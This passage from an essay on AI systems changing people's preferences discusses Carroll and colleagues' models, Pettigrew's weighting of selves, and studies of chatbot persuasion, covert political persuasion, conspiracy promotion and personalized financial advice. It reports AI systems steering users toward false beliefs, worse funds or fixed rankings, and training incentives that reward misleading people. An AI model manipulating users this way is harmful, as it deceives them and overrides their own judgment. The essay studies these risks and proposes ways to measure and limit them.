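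These two objectives give the right result for Bob if he should be left alone, as seems plausible. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, although some would find that paternalistic. But her ratings are the same as Bob's, so an AI whose objective uses only those numbers can't leave Bob alone and also nudge Diana.

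A fuller description would distinguish the two cases, since conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on what the model leaves out. But someone who adds these facts also assumes that false beliefs discredit a preference, or that health supports one. These normative assumptions are sensible and most people would share them, but they would be harder to agree on if an AI were deciding whether to encourage someone's interest in a religion or a political party.

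Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either let an AI act only when it clearly makes things better, which often means it does nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because people help their friends and children in acceptable ways without any theory of changing selves.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

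In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person whose values change as something like a group. He argues that the person should choose by a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves value each outcome, so no one self has full control. Past selves can have a claim if, for instance, they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

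The answer then depends on the weights. Give Bob's present self a weight of w, and let his later selves share the remaining 1 − w. If the AI always leaves him alone, all of his selves are the same and rate each step at 10. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, his present self rates each step at −100 and his later selves rate it at 100, so the average is

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w.

This is more than 10 whenever w is below 0.45. If Bob has one self for each step and they all count equally, his present self has half the weight over two steps, which is enough to protect him. Over three steps it has only a third, so equal weights no longer protect him and lead to the same answer as maximizing satisfaction at each moment.

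The result also depends on which selves count. So far, the conspiracy theorist has counted only if the AI creates him. If he counted in both cases, his objection to Bob being left alone would matter too, and Bob's present self would need about 65% of the weight to be safe.

Pettigrew leaves people largely free to choose how much weight to give their different selves, which suits someone deciding for themselves. A modeler deciding for Bob can't rely on this freedom. If it asks him now, he will give no weight to the conspiracy theorist he could become, and if it asks him after he has become one, he will give no weight to his present self. The modeler could ignore any self that its own influence would create, but then it would also have to ignore Diana's wish, after a workout, that the trainer had nudged her sooner.

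### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Real AI systems do change people's preferences, at least their preferences about AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. OpenAI provided the conversation data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

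| Topic of conversation | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points after personal conversations and fell by 1.2 after impersonal ones. Familiarity can't explain the difference, since everyone used ChatGPT daily. The three groups started at different levels, but Shi and colleagues still found a clear difference after adjusting for this. Drop-out is a bigger concern, because the analysis includes fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been the most likely to quit.

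These people may have learned that talking to an AI was better than they had thought. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues let participants choose whether to tell an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People who had wanted a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Their opinion of it rose to about where the people who had chosen AI had started. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

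The drop in willingness to talk to humans is harder to explain as learning. Thirty conversations with ChatGPT can't have taught anyone that their friends are bad listeners. Perhaps people who had found a good listener in ChatGPT needed their friends less for this. Or perhaps they were losing the desire to confide in people, as the lonely man did with his companion app. The study recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to, so it can't distinguish these explanations. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, but that is only a correlation. It might mean that validation helps people, or that they find it pleasant.

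It would be easier to call the change learning if people's lives went better as a result, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, give some reason to doubt that they do. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The people who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some reported that without it they had asked other people for help. So an assistant may reduce people's contact with one another even if they never confide in it and nobody designed it to have this effect.

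### Arguments that people notice and arguments they don't

AI systems can be very effective at changing political opinions when they try to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with almost 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for a charity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of such conversations remained a month later.

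But it seems much harder to change opinions without people noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

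This is the best evidence so far that even systems that aim to influence people can have little effect. Velez and colleagues argue that earlier experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because outside an experiment nobody has to sit through a chatbot's arguments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has shown up in the real world. Systems that don't aim to influence people may have even less effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model persuaded people when instructed to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect when it only informed them.

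The covert chatbot could argue about economic policy only when its users brought it up, which they may seldom have done. A companion app is relevant to its user's loneliness every evening. Opinions about a policy may also be firmer than preferences about whom to confide in, since people hear about politics from many other sources. Using ChatGPT changed its users' preferences by about ten points without their hearing any argument for AI, and an experiment on covert argument can't rule out that kind of change.

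*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to Bob's case. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. The AI that promoted the theory was rated more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and people who talked to it came away trusting AI more. A developer who trained the system on those ratings would be rewarding it for misleading people. Later corrections did reverse the increase in belief.

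### Personalized financial advice

Investment advice is a useful test of influence on choices that have no right answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies' stocks, chosen so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI and ranked the stocks again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, assigned by rotation. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, age and values.

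People who heard the personalized arguments changed their ranking more often than the others did (59.2% compared with 35.0%) and moved further toward the AI's ranking. They noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate its advice as more correct, or trust or like the AI more.

The AI had a ranking to defend before it knew anything about the person, and it would have used the person's job and values to argue for a different ranking if it had been given one. This counts against the defense that personalization helped people see how the evidence bore on their own goals, because that kind of help should have pulled each person toward the ranking that suited them. Both groups also heard arguments based on the same facts about the companies, so the extra movement from personalization is hard to describe as learning about stocks.

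People can also act on advice without learning much from it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI mostly told them to cut back. The conversations changed their planned and actual spending but barely changed how well they understood inflation. They may have been sensibly relying on an expert, as most of us do with a dentist. But a modeler that watched only their spending might conclude that they had come to value saving more.

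### Shorter horizons

Developers could try to remove the incentive to influence people by making AI systems plan less far ahead. With a horizon of two steps, the AI leaves Bob alone, because the one step he enjoys after being converted only cancels out the loss from converting him. A system also can't learn in training any method of influence that takes more steps than its horizon.

Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people's preferences, but it doesn't remove the influence itself and can create new incentives. Clickbait gets a reader's attention immediately but lowers their trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon will account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A modeler with a short horizon would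 also be poor at helping Omar with his pension.

A system's horizon can be hard to determine. Suppose a company trains many versions of a chatbot to please users with each reply, then keeps the version that retains the most users after six months. The company has selected for long-term influence even though no version plans ahead.

### Active choice and random defaults

Mary's employer could leave both plans unticked and make her choose. That would remove the default, which is the main influence on her. The order and descriptions of the plans would still affect her, and an assistant that earned a commission on Gold would still have a reason to describe it favorably. In the stock experiment, many people moved toward the AI's view even though they made their own rankings, the AI regularly reminded them that the decision was theirs, and the instructions said that keeping their ranking was as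 acceptable as changing it.

Alternatively, the employer could toss a coin to pick each worker's default. No one could then use the default to push the workforce toward one plan. But Mary would still come to prefer whichever plan the coin gave her, so random assignment doesn't make a worker's preference more truly her own. Someone would also have to decide which plans go into the draw.

Varying the presentation for one person is more informative. If an assistant lists Bronze first on Monday and Gold first on Thursday, and Mary picks the first option both times, she and the modeler both learn that she has no settled preference. The modeler can then stop treating her Monday answer as an instruction. This works only for choices that she can put off or repeat.

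### Asking permission

A system could ask people whether they want it to influence them. Diana might tell her trainer to ignore her when she says she is too tired, and nagging she has asked for is different from nagging she hasn't. But the trainer is still influencing her, and if it can gain by going beyond what she agreed to, it still has an incentive to do so.

Asking for consent mostly shifts the problem to choosing when to ask. Diana will agree if the trainer asks her after a run and refuse if it asks her on the couch. A modeler that could predict both answers would determine which one it got by choosing when to ask. It could ask at both times and act only if she agreed twice, but then her refusal on the couch would again be a veto that keeps her there.

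People would also need to be able to resist influence they hadn't agreed to, and knowing about it doesn't seem to be enough. In a study described in Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank stood to gain made no difference. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which most people believed the label, but the messages persuaded them just as well.

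Limiting what a system may tell people has worked better than warning them. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. That instruction would protect Bob, whose conversion depends on falsehoods. It wouldn't have helped the investors who ranked drug companies, because the AI had instructions to take its figures and arguments about the stocks from profiles the investors could see.

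Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The personalized stock advice fits neither description well. Participants could inspect every reason, but they couldn't see that the AI would have found equally personal reasons for the opposite ranking. Requiring an assistant to show the best case for each option, tailored with equal care, would reduce the incentive to favor one side, but the assistant would still have to decide what counts as equal care.

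### Comparing with life without the system

The remaining remedy is to limit how much people differ from how they would have been without the AI, as Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence does. If developers could enforce a limit of zero, they would remove all influence and any gain from it, but they would also end up with the constrained objective, which rarely lets an AI do anything. With a looser limit, an AI that gained from influence would have reason to influence people as much as the limit allowed.

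The answer then depends on the baseline. Zhao and colleagues show that researchers can measure one by observing what happens when people stop using AI for two weeks. But their participants had used AI before and lived among people who still did, so the study doesn't show what they would have been like if AI assistants had never existed. When they gave up AI, they also turned to friends and colleagues, who influence people too. For someone who grows up with an AI tutor, there may be no version of them without AI to compare with.

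For some systems, it isn't clear what doing nothing would be. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If a feed's designers counted clickbait as inaction instead, switching to serious news would use up the allowance for influence.

### How to show that influence is small

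An experiment could avoid part of this difficulty by comparing AI systems with each other. Researchers would build two equally useful versions of an assistant that lean in opposite directions, for example toward career or family, or toward confiding in AI or in friends. They would randomly assign each person one version for a year, then compare what the two groups did and what they wanted, using several ways of asking. They would repeat the comparison some months after everyone had stopped using the assistant. If the groups hardly differed, it would matter little which version someone had, and nobody would have to decide which one was neutral.

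A third group with no assistant would reveal changes that both versions caused, such as a growing preference for AI company. The study would also need a version trained to maximize its users' satisfaction over the whole year, because that kind of system would have converted Bob. If that version changed people no more than the others, the incentive would be less dangerous in practice than it looks in the model.

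A small study can easily miss a difference, so failing to find one would not be enough. Researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would accept as small. If they chose a tenth of a standard deviation and there was really no difference, they would need about 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out anything larger. They should also look beyond averages, because an average change of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in 40, possibly the lonely man, moved by two standard deviations.

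Even good results would apply only to the assistants studied, so researchers would have to repeat the study as AI systems improved. It would be encouraging if deliberate persuasion became more powerful while assistants that were not trying to change anyone still had small effects. If those effects grew too, results from today's chatbots would be a poor guide to a superintelligent modeler.
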